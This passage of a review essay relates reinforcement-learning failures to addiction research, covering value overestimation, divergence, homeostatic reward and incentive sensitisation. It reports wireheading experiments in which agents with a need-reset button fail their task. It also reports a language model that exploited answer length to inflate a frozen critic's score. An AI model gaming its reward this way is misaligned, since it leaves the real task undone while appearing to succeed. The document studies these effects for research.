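*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) reports a much larger study of 1,375 runs. The agents moved around small grid worlds and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Prasad produced each "disorder" by changing one number, called a knob. Anxious agents lost reward when a threat was in view, and manic agents lost it when none was. Depressed agents lost reward for every step forward. Impulsive agents had a lower discount factor. Agents with post-traumatic stress received a shock on one tile of the short route to the goal. Compulsive checkers earned a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, and addicted agents earned one for each step they spent on a drug tile in the corner opposite the goal.

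Without the bonus, agents never stayed on the drug tile. With bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 per step, they spent 2, 0, 50 and 76 per cent of their time there, averaged over ten agents at each dose. Prasad describes all seven dose-responses as graded, but this one has a clear threshold. Prasad places it near 0.05 and compares it with the escalation of drug-taking in animals. The comparison is doubtful because Prasad's curve comes from separate agents trained with different bonuses, whereas an escalating rat takes more and more of the same drug as the weeks pass, as does Redish's simulated agent.

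The bonus also made the drug the right choice. This is clearest in a follow-up in a three-dimensional world, where the agents saw only raw pixels. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, an episode lasted at most 250 steps, and the smallest drug bonus was 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that needs 50 steps to reach the drug and then stays there collects a discounted reward of about 5.2. The agents spent between 63 and 78 per cent of their time on the drug, depending on the dose.

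Prasad bases this knob on Redish's model and calls the bonus "non-habituating". This differs from being non-compensable, because a critic can still learn to predict a reward that stays the same size however often it comes. Prasad's formula adds a constant to r whenever the agent is on the tile, so the value of staying there can't exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the value of an endless stay.

The checking bonus shows how abruptly a repeatable reward can take over an agent's behaviour. An early version penalised uncertainty and made the agents check less. Prasad then gave them a fixed bonus for every return to the checkpoint. Small bonuses had no effect, but above a certain size the agents circled the checkpoint and never finished the task. No bonus size produced an intermediate amount of checking. The goal gives its reward once, but the bonus can be collected repeatedly, so the best policy switches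 to circling once the bonuses add up to more than the goal's reward. The abrupt change came from this switch and not from runaway learning. To get a graded response, Prasad halved the bonus at each return within an episode, which caps the total at twice the starting amount. Agents then checked more as the bonus rose, on up to 29 per cent of steps, and still finished the task at all but the largest bonus.

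One objection is that any penalty or bonus of the same size would have similar effects. Prasad tested this for anxiety by keeping the penalty's size and frequency but removing its connection to visible threats. Prasad shuffled the threat scores among agents, replaced them with random numbers, or tied the penalty to something else. With the real penalty, no agent took the risky route to the better goal. With the altered ones, at most 20 per cent avoided that route. The same test gave weaker results for mania. There was no such test for addiction, and it is hard to say what one would have been, since a harmless tile with an equal bonus would present the learner with exactly the same problem as the drug tile.

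Prasad's most informative experiment removed the modification that induced each disorder from the worst-affected agents and continued their training, with five agents per disorder. Time on the drug tile fell to zero, compared with 68 per cent in agents that kept the bonus. Mania and checking also disappeared, but avoidance mostly persisted. The anxious agents chose the risky goal only 20 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for healthy agents, and the spread of the results is consistent with one of the five recovering fully. The agents with post-traumatic stress did the same.

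The difference comes from what each agent experiences afterwards. An agent on the drug tile finds at its next step that the tile no longer gives a reward, so δ turns negative and the tile's value falls. An agent that always avoids the feared route never learns that it is safe. Prasad divides the disorders into distortions of reward, which disappear with their cause, and habits of avoidance. Depression fits this division badly because it came from a penalty in the reward, yet the agents recovered only partly when the penalty was removed. It does fit the explanation from experience, because an agent that stands still cannot discover that moving is no longer penalized.

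Adding a reward to the feared route did not help, because the avoidant agents never went there to receive it. Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. Afterwards the anxious agents chose the feared route 93 per cent of the time and the traumatised ones 90 per cent. Exposure therapy for people works on the same principle, so the agents' avoidance plausibly resembles human avoidance both in why it persists and in how it responds to treatment.

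Prasad considers the simulated addict's quick recovery consistent with clinical experience, but rats that have gone weeks without a drug can seek it more strongly than before. The simulated addict learned a flawed reward correctly and changed its behaviour when the reward changed, so it had neither Redish's biased prediction error nor an addict's persistence.

### Reward as relief

In both of these studies the drug is worth the same at every dose. Food and water are not, since a meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into the definition of reward. The body has a set point for each of several quantities, such as glucose or temperature. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from those set points, and reward is the fall in drive:

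r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a single quantity has a set point of 10, and the drive is the distance from it. An animal at 6 that eats 3 units moves to 9. Its drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If an animal at 10 eats the same meal, its drive rises from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3.

Without discounting, the total of these rewards depends only on where the animal starts and ends, because moving away from the set point is punished exactly as much as returning is rewarded. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk on which descents count as rewards and climbs as punishments. Two walkers with the same start and finish get the same total, even if one of them spent an hour on the summit. With discounting, their totals differ because earlier relief counts for more. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises discounted reward of this kind also minimises its discounted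 deviations from the set point.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later uses of the idea in simulated agents and robots. It also connects the idea with reward shaping, in which a designer adds small rewards for progress to help an agent learn a task whose main reward is rare.

The same definition gives a theory of addiction quite different from Redish's. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) proposes that cocaine raises some internal quantity, probably related to the effects of dopamine in the striatum, and is rewarding because it relieves a deficit. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it again. The theory explains a well-known result from Serge Ahmed and George Koob. Rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day kept their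 intake steady, while rats with six hours a day gradually increased theirs to 200 per cent above the first group's. In the model, the set point recovers during 23 hours without the drug but not during 18. The rise and recovery balanced at about three hours of daily access in the simulations.

A new prediction of the theory is that a rat should catch up with a burst of doses when the dose suddenly shrinks. In earlier theories of drug regulation, a rat takes a dose as soon as its drug level drops below the set point, so smaller doses should only make it settle into a faster rhythm. In the newer model, the rat waits until a full dose would carry it past the set point, so it is already well below the set point when a small dose arrives. Keramati and colleagues cut the dose to an eighth for 21 rats, and the next two intervals between infusions were shorter than the later ones, as predicted.

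One difficulty is that cocaine has no value in this model unless the animal has a deficit before its first dose. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so most would need to have this deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that barren cages cause it, and they cite studies in which rats in richer surroundings took less of a drug. But they have no measure of the deficit apart from the drug-taking it is supposed to explain.

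In this theory, the prediction error δ is unbiased. The rat correctly predicts how much relief a dose will bring and plans accordingly. The amount of relief it needs grows, but only until its set point reaches a ceiling. On this account, addiction is a case of flawed reward in which the drug makes the flaw worse. The rewards of the Snake and grid-world agents were fixed in advance, so they could not worsen in this way.

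### An agent that can reset its own needs

Reward as relief has attracted some interest in AI safety because an agent that can obtain only so much relief should have little to gain from extreme behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit protects a task in practice.

The main task was a standard grid puzzle in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, with less for slower solutions. The agent also had three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, which each began at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. Seeing a new view slightly reduced the need to explore, picking up an object reduced the need to grasp, and opening or closing the door reduced the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 at the start, and any fall in drive counted as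 reward. In half of the comparison, the agent had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. This is wireheading in the strict sense, because the action changes the quantity from which the program computes the reward and does nothing in the puzzle.

However often the agent uses the button, its total relief cannot exceed 0.75. The rewards over an episode of T steps are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

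Every intermediate drive is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to D₀ − D_T. Since D_T cannot be negative, the total is at most D₀, or 0.75, and discounting does not raise this limit. If the agent presses the button at once, it collects the full 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, all three reach 0.25 after 40 steps, and the drive is 0.1875. The agent has lost 0.1875 in small amounts over those steps, and its next press only recovers that loss.

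An agent that never solves the puzzle can therefore earn no more than 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that in every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then going to the goal. The reward was sound in that the best policy was to use the button and still do the task.

Only 2 of 80 PPO agents solved the puzzle when they had the button, compared with 71 of 80 that had the same random seeds and no button. In a second puzzle, 0 of 20 agents succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 succeeded without it.

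These agents acted almost at random and did not become compulsive button-pressers. The entropy of their actions, a measure of randomness that peaks at 1.95 when seven actions are equally likely, had medians between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four groups with the button. Where needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than the one step in seven expected by chance. Where needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19 to 27 per cent of steps. This kept their needs low and collected 93 to 96 per cent of the possible relief, but less than half of the available reward.

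Most of the agents that failed never learned the route to the goal, so they had no skill to give up for relief. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once by accident, typically after about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had begun to learn the route before their success declined. An addict who neglects a job he once did well is therefore a poor analogy for most of these agents.

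The update contains no non-compensable error. The network's input includes the current needs, so the critic can learn how much relief a press will bring, and the error then disappears. Metoyer suggests instead that even random pressing collects nearly all of the relief, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. PPO may make this worse, because it usually rescales the advantages in each batch. Metoyer has not tested the explanation. Agents with a button failed without the rescaling too, but so did agents that had only the task reward, so that comparison is inconclusive. All the agents with a button used the same setting for PPO's bonus for varied behaviour. Since the failed agents acted almost at random, a smaller bonus might have changed the result.

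The needs themselves were not the problem. With rescaling and slow-growing needs, 20 of 20 agents solved the puzzle when they had needs and no button, 11 of 20 when they had only the task reward, and 1 of 20 when they had both needs and button. Metoyer then charged for each press:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the puzzle | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
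| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The result at a penalty of 0.1 per press surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would succeed. A likely reason is that penalties, unlike relief, do not cancel out over an episode. An agent that presses at random, on one step in seven, incurs a discounted total penalty of about 0.14 when each press is penalized by 0.01, which offsets only a small part of its relief. At 0.1 the total is about 1.43, nearly twice the most that relief can bring, so random pressing becomes a clear loss. The agents still learned more slowly at this penalty than agents without a button, and 7 of the 20 kept pressing at least once per episode.

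This cure does not fit the usual advice well. Africa and Ting recommend a better reward when agents exploit a flawed one, and a design in which agents cannot control the reward signal when the problem is wireheading. Metoyer's agents kept control of the signal, yet they solved the task once the reward included a penalty for using it. Changing the reward worked even though the reward had not been at fault, so a successful repair does not show what caused the problem.

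Outward behaviour also does not show whether the fault lies in the learning or in the reward, as another of Metoyer's comparisons illustrates. Some agents without a button repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, since each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, nine of ten ended up doing this. Their other two needs went unmet, and they averaged a discounted return of −0.94, while solving the puzzle would have given at least 0.97 on any of the layouts. Metoyer trained another group with a fixed bonus for each pick-up or door movement in place of the needs. All 20 of those agents handled the key in the same way, about 297 times per episode, and collected a total bonus of 77. They had learned a flawed reward well, but the two groups would look much the same in a recording.

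Metoyer could separate the cases because the puzzles are small enough for a program to find the shortest solution to each layout and add up its reward. Nobody can do that for the tasks developers train language models on. Metoyer speculates that a model trained partly on its own grades, along with a rare reward for real success, might fail as the button agents did, but has no data on this.

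## Value estimates that inflate or diverge in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce values that are too high even when the reward is sound, without a drug or a relief button. In TD learning, an estimate moves towards a target, r + γV(next), which includes another estimate. If that other estimate is too high, the learner copies part of the excess. And if raising an estimate also raises its target, the estimate can keep rising without reaching it. Redish's addicted agent has a different problem, because the drug's dopamine surge keeps δ positive regardless of the target.

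### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning builds its target from the highest Q-value estimate at the next step, which is more likely than the others to be too high. The resulting overestimation is called maximisation bias. If ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. Maximisation bias resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

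The bias grows when it feeds into later targets. Suppose all ten actions lead back to the same situation without any reward, γ is 0.9, and fresh noise enters each time the learner computes a target. The target then averages 0.9(V + 1.54), so V climbs until

V = 0.9(V + 1.54), which gives V = 1.386/0.1 ≈ 13.9.

The true value is 0, but the value estimate V rises until it reaches 13.9, where the prediction error δ averages zero. The overvaluation is therefore bounded. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a simulation that added fresh noise to every target in this way, and in which Q-learning settled on values above the best achievable ones.

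The noise often shrinks with experience, but the inflated values can persist long afterwards. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt had a program learn the value of 170 one-dollar roulette bets and of walking away. Nearly every bet loses about five cents on average, so walking away, worth 0, is the best choice. After 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The discount factor was 0.95, so the average target for a bet was about 0.95 × 22.67 − 0.05 = $21.48. The prediction error was therefore about −$1.17, and the values were falling, but extremely slowly, because the learning rate had shrunk to 1/100,000 and each target included 95 per cent of the inflated value. A non-compensable error would still have been positive.

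Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. To update A, the learner picks the next action with the highest value in A but uses that action's value from B. An action whose value in A is too high by chance is no more likely than any other to have a high value in B, so in the ten-action example the target averages 0. The method can also underestimate. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same noise as before, the learner picks the worse action about 24 per cent of the time, and the value taken from B averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1. The target in ordinary Q-learning would average 1.20.

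In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) compared the value estimates of DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, with the returns it actually earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. DQN already had a "target network", an older copy of itself that supplies the values in its learning targets. Double DQN, the paper's modified version, picks the action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the older copy. The median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of a human tester's.

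Overestimation causes problems when some actions are overestimated more than others. If every value is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same. DQN played Pong perfectly while slightly overestimating its expected return.

Double DQN reduced the bias, but Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that it still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the older copy of the network it uses to value actions shares most of the current network's errors. They instead trained two sets of Q-values, each using the other to value its chosen actions. This lowered overestimation in 42 games and raised the typical score by 31 per cent. Completely separate networks were the least biased, but they pushed many estimates below the true values and raised the typical score by only 23 per cent.

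Recent theory supports the idea that upward errors are more dangerous than downward ones. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives a tighter limit for negative errors than for positive ones, because taking the maximum can amplify positive errors. These are worst-case limits, so a particular run may not show the difference. Large teams of agents make the problem worse, since a central learner has to compare every combination of their actions. According to *QSIM* (2026), the upper limit on the upward bias grows with the square root of the number of agents.

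### When the target runs away

Maximisation bias inflates values by a limited amount. Unbounded growth has a different cause, and the simplest known example has no rewards, noise or choice of actions. State A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. The estimated values of A and B are w and 2w, where w is a single learned weight. Since there are no rewards, the correct weight is 0.

Suppose the learner updates only A's value. The prediction error is δ = 0 + γ(2w) − w = (2γ − 1)w, so

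w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w.

If γ is above 0.5 and w is not exactly 0, each update moves w further from 0. With γ at 0.9, α at 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, every update multiplies w by 1.08:

| Updates | Value of A (w) | Target (1.8w) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 3.89 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 84.4 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 3,960 | 1,760 |

The learner raises A's value to close the gap, but the shared weight raises B's value by twice as much, and the gap widens.

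This error is non-compensable, like the one in Redish's model, but it has a different source. If a researcher held B's value at 2 and let only A's change, A would settle at 1.8 and δ would reach zero, whereas a drug's surge would keep δ positive even then. The value in Redish's model rises at a steady rate, but here the increases grow exponentially. A drug also pushes value only upwards, whereas this rule would have driven w to −2,200 if it had started at −1, giving a runaway aversion to a harmless state.

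Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the three conditions behind this failure the "deadly triad". The first is function approximation, in which values share parameters, so changing one value changes others. The second is bootstrapping, the use of the learner's own estimates in the target. The third is off-policy data, where the learner updates states in different proportions than its own behaviour would visit them. Removing any one of these fixes the example. If A and B had separate table entries, raising A would not change B. If the learner used the actual return as its target, the target would be 0. If it updated B as often as its own behaviour would visit B, those updates would reduce w. With γ at 0.9, two updates of B exactly offset one of A, and more than two for each update of A bring w back to 0.

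*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a version in which γ is 0.99 and 99 per cent of the data come from A. The correct answer, w = 0, is available to the learner from the start, but the updates move w away from 0.

DQN combines all three conditions, yet it learned to play dozens of games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) investigated why by training 336 variants of it on 57 games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond 100 "soft divergence". It occurred in 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning, which had no target network, and in about 10 per cent of those with double Q-learning. No run's values grew without limit, though many passed a million before falling back below 100.

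Bootstrapping had the largest effect on divergence. When plain Q-learning used its own estimate after a single step, 94 per cent of runs diverged softly, compared with 21 per cent when it first added up ten steps of real rewards. Concentrating on transitions with large errors, which makes the data more off-policy, also increased divergence. To the team's surprise, larger networks diverged more often than small ones, although they also tended to play better. Values also recovered in the two-state example when the team gave it one more learnable parameter, shooting up at first and then returning to 0.

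Value estimates in deep Q-learning rise and then recover, so they are a poor match for the endless growth in Redish's model. But recovery can take a long time. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) gave an actor-critic agent 1,000 random samples of experience and updated it up to 100,000 times on those alone. Its value estimates exploded, even for actions in the data, and the longer this went on, the longer the agent later took to learn the task. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard guard against overestimation, did not prevent the explosion, but rescaling the critic's internal features to a fixed length did. This suggests that the problem was how the network fitted its targets and that maximisation bias was at most the trigger.

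This kind of normalisation has since become routine. *QF3* (2026) lists it among the methods that now keep Q-learning stable at large scale, along with very large batches and critics that estimate the distribution of possible returns instead of the average. It still identifies actors' tendency to exploit a critic's overestimates as a core difficulty.

### Actions missing from the data

An agent that acts in the world can correct a value that is too high, because it will try the overrated action and receive less reward than it predicted. An offline agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour, such as patient files or a robot's logs, and cannot test its estimates by trying actions. Its network still produces a value for every action, including those that never appear in the record. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the maximum in the learning target selects them.

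Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents on the same data at the same time in a simulated hopping task. One agent collected the data by acting, and the other only learned from them. The acting agent's value estimates were stable. The passive agent performed worse in every trial, and its estimates were unstable or diverged. When the passive agent learned from a record of expert behaviour instead, it soon came to prefer actions that the expert had never taken, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

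An offline learner's overvaluation survives only because the agent never tests it, much like the avoidance in Prasad's experiments. Letting the agent act would usually correct the error. Drug users, by contrast, take the overvalued drug again and again, and in Redish's model more doses make the error worse.

Some of these errors also amplify themselves, as in the two-state example. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this "self-excitation". Updating the value of a recorded action changes the network's weights, which can raise the value of an unseen action at the next step by even more. The team derived a measure of this effect from the network's gradients, and values diverged when it was positive. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and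 the network did collapse there. Their analysis left out target networks and other safeguards that practical systems use. Such precise forecasts are possible only because the growth comes from the network's own structure, and nobody could make one for a brain.

The remedies mostly keep the learner close to what it has seen. Fujimoto and colleagues restricted it to actions that resemble those in the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead lowered the values of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. They added a penalty to half the usual squared prediction error:

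penalty = c × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

The constant c sets the penalty's strength. When values are stored in a simple table, the penalty lowers each action's target by c(p/q − 1), where p is how often the policy would choose the action and q is how often it appears in the data. Suppose c is 1 and the policy chooses equally between two actions that make up 90 and 10 per cent of the data. The rare action's value falls by 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 and the common one's rises by 0.44, so the policy's average value falls by 1.78. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with c large enough, the learner's estimate of its own policy's value is very unlikely to exceed the true value. Their method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

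As q approaches 0, the reduction c(p/q − 1) grows without limit. *RankQ* (2026) identifies this as a weakness in practice, since long offline training can make the values of unseen actions very low. A later variant, calibrated Q-learning, limits the reduction so that the learner doesn't reject good actions. *ANCHOR* (2026) still builds on the original method to train agents that learn offline first and then practise.

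When Yue and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of some standard datasets, the values diverged in every method they tried, including the conservative ones. They then added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that learning about one input has less effect on very different ones. This addresses the cause of the divergence, the link between an estimate and its target, by weakening it. Conservative Q-learning's total score on nine tasks rose from about 50 to 300.

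Behaviour can become extreme even when value estimates stay close to the truth. Some methods start from a pretrained policy, multiply each action's probability by e^(βQ), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If the critic overrates one action by 0.1, that action's odds rise by a factor of 1.1 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 100. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a general limit of this exponential kind. An agent choosing one action almost every time is therefore poor evidence that its value estimates have run away.

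### Critics in language-model training

Most of the conditions for divergence are weak or absent when developers train a critic for a language model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the current model writes a batch of answers, a frozen reward model scores them, and the critic learns to predict the resulting returns. The data are therefore nearly on-policy. The critic also estimates the value of what the model actually does, so its target contains no maximum over noisy estimates.

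A setting called λ controls how much bootstrapping remains. At 0 the target relies on the critic's own next estimate, and at 1 it consists entirely of real rewards. *VAPO* (2025), a method for training models on long chains of reasoning, sets λ to 1 for the critic. The target then cannot rise with the estimate, so the kind of growth in the two-state example cannot occur.

These critics still make mistakes, but more ordinary ones. Developers often start a critic from a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score finished answers, whereas a critic must value unfinished ones. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that this mismatch gave words near the start of an answer advantages that were too high. Training therefore favoured early words over later ones, and answers shrank until the model no longer reasoned at length. Training the critic on a fixed policy until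 it was accurate, before training the policy itself, prevented this. *TPPO* (2026) reports that as training went on, critics also became less accurate at predicting whether a step of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success.

Partly for such reasons, many developers have dropped the critic and use the average score of several answers as the baseline. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the change to the difficulty and cost of training an accurate critic at this scale, and proposes a critic that reasons in words before it gives a value. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability to how developers update the policy, and reports less instability when each update is small.

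In an experiment from the same paper, the model's only reward was the learned value score of a frozen critic, taken from an ordinary training run on mathematics problems. At first the model did better than one trained on verified answers, but it later lost the gain. The critic's score depended partly on the length of an answer, and the model learned to exploit that. Correcting the score for length and reducing it to pass or fail prevented this. A frozen critic cannot inflate its own estimates, so the problem was a flawed reward, not a runaway value. It still resembles maximisation bias in that searching for the highest score favours answers the critic overrates.

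## Wanting without liking, and inputs optimised to be preferred

In the cases so far, an agent pursued something too much because the reward was flawed or because it had learned too high a value. In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that even when the learned value of a drug cue is accurate, the brain can turn it into far too much motivation when the person next meets the cue. This can happen even if the prediction errors are correct and the person doesn't enjoy the drug.

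### Incentive sensitisation

Robinson and Berridge distinguish "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", or incentive salience, the pull a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour. In their theory, dopamine produces wanting and has little to do with liking. Heavy drug use makes the dopamine system over-reactive in vulnerable people. This change, called sensitisation, can last long after withdrawal ends. A drug cue then triggers a pulse of wanting. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) calls the result "irrational wants", because people may know that the drug is neither very pleasant nor worth taking, and may wish to abstain.

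The best evidence for the distinction comes from rats. Like human babies, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives experimenters a measure of liking separate from how hard an animal works for food. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' striatum. The rats stopped seeking food but still licked their lips at sugar. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge raised dopamine instead, by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens. When a sugar cue appeared, the rats pressed much more often on a lever that had once earned sugar, but their facial reactions to sugar did not increase.

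In a 2025 review of the first thirty years of incentive-sensitisation theory, Robinson and Berridge kept its two main claims, that dopamine drives wanting but not liking, and that drugs can sensitise some individuals for a long time. They compared it with theories that explain addiction by withdrawal, habit or weak self-control, and discussed how it might apply to behavioural addictions, where no drug causes the sensitisation.

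Brain scans of people give mixed support to Robinson and Berridge's sensitisation theory. Isabelle Boileau and colleagues (2006) gave ten healthy men three doses of amphetamine, and found that a further dose released more dopamine than the first had, even a year later. But in people already addicted to cocaine, Nora Volkow's group and others found that a stimulant released less dopamine than usual. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitisation shows mainly in the presence of drug cues, which a scanner room lacks. That is plausible, since sensitisation in rats also depends on where they are given the drug, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

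### A multiplier on learned value

Zhang and colleagues expressed the theory as a small change to TD learning. To get a cue's incentive salience, their model takes its learned value, r + γV(next), and multiplies the reward r by a factor κ (kappa), which reflects the state of the body at that moment:

wanting = κr + γV(next)

When κ equals 1, wanting equals the learned value. Hunger, amphetamine or sensitisation can raise κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1.

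Suppose a bell is followed by a light, the light is followed by sugar worth 5, and γ is 0.9. After training, the light has a value of 5 and the bell has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Amphetamine then raises κ to 2. Wanting for the light rises to 2 × 5 = 10, while wanting for the bell stays at 4.5, because no reward directly follows the bell. When the drug wears off, wanting for the light returns to 5, because the drug did not change what the animal had learned.

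Amy Tindell and colleagues, in Berridge's laboratory, had already recorded something like this uneven effect. Their rats heard two tones, one after the other, before receiving a sugar pellet. Electrodes measured the firing of cells in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. The cells normally responded most to the first tone, the earliest sign of reward. Amphetamine or earlier sensitisation increased their response to the second tone relative to the first.

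Multiplying by a positive κ can't make a negative value positive, so Zhang and colleagues also proposed a version that adds the logarithm of κ. In their simulations, a cue for an unpleasant taste reaches a learned value of about −1.25. A κ of 10 would change that to −12.5 by multiplication, but to −1.25 + 2.30 = +1.05 by addition. They recommend multiplying when a state changes how strongly an animal wants something, and adding when it switches the animal between wanting and avoiding it. The modeller therefore has some freedom to choose the version that fits.

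*Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* (Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, 2023), which Redish co-authored, criticises the model for leaving the source of κ unexplained. If κ is 2 and the reward is 5, the agent acts as if the reward were 10. κ would magnify harms too, so a drug user who met an unexpected harm should give up the drug more readily than other pleasures, whereas many users do the opposite.

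Their alternative applies salience to learning by multiplying each prediction error by 1 + log[(δ + δ̄)² + 1], plus a term for delay, where δ̄ is the average recent error. If δ̄ is 1, a gain of δ = +1 has a weight of 1 + log 5 = 2.61, while a loss of δ = −1 has a weight of 1, leaving out the delay term. Salience in this model only scales prediction errors, so it has no effect when δ is zero and can't by itself explain a rat that suddenly wants something without any new experience of it.

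### Salt-deprived rats and sign-trackers

In 2013, Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) and Berridge found that rats could be drawn to a cue for a taste they had only ever found disgusting. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, the rats got a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, and whenever another did, they got salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. They learned to turn away from the salt lever. The experimenters then used a hormone and a diuretic to deplete the rats' sodium for the first time in their lives. At the next test, the levers appeared without any liquid, and the rats jumped on the salt lever and gnawed it. In a related experiment, cells in the ventral pallidum fired weakly at a salt cue before depletion, but about as strongly as at a sugar cue afterwards.

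A TD learner with one stored value per cue could not do this. If the salt lever ended training with a value of −1, it would still have that value at the test, because no salt had arrived in the meantime to produce a prediction error. If the learner treated sodium depletion as an entirely new situation, the lever's value would start again at 0, and the rat would ignore it.

The standard reply is that the rats had also learned a model of the world. In model-based learning, an animal learns which events follow which, then works out a value from its current needs when it has to act. A rat that has learned that a lever brings salt can value the lever highly as soon as it needs salt. Peter Dayan and Berridge argued this in 2014, concluding that even simple reactions to cues must draw on some model of the outcome.

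The model would also need to include the value of salt to a depleted body, which these rats had never experienced. Rats often need such experience before they adjust a learned action. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats trained to press for food while hungry kept pressing just as much when full, until they had eaten that food on a full stomach. The salt-depleted rats' valuation of salt must therefore have been inborn. Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward as relief similarly requires the animal to know how far an outcome would move its body towards the set point. The experiment rules out a single cached value as the source of wanting, but prediction errors could still have taught the rats which lever went with salt.

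Some rats are drawn to a cue even when nothing about their needs has changed. When a lever slides in for eight seconds before each food pellet, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it, though this does nothing to bring the food. Others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the food tray. Shelly Flagel and colleagues (2011) compared two lines of rats from a breeding programme, one made up almost entirely of sign-trackers and the other of goal-trackers. Over six days, with 25 pairings a day, both lines learned their responses at about the same rate. In the sign-trackers' nucleus accumbens, the dopamine response moved from the pellet to the lever, as expected of a prediction-error signal. In the goal-trackers, both the lever and the pellet continued to trigger dopamine release.

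Flagel's team also trained rats for a week while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, then tested them without the drug. The sign-tracking line had failed to learn to approach the lever, but the goal-tracking line had learned to go to the tray normally. If a dopamine error signal trained one value for the lever in every rat, rats that learned equally well should have shown similar dopamine patterns, and blocking dopamine should have impaired learning in both lines.

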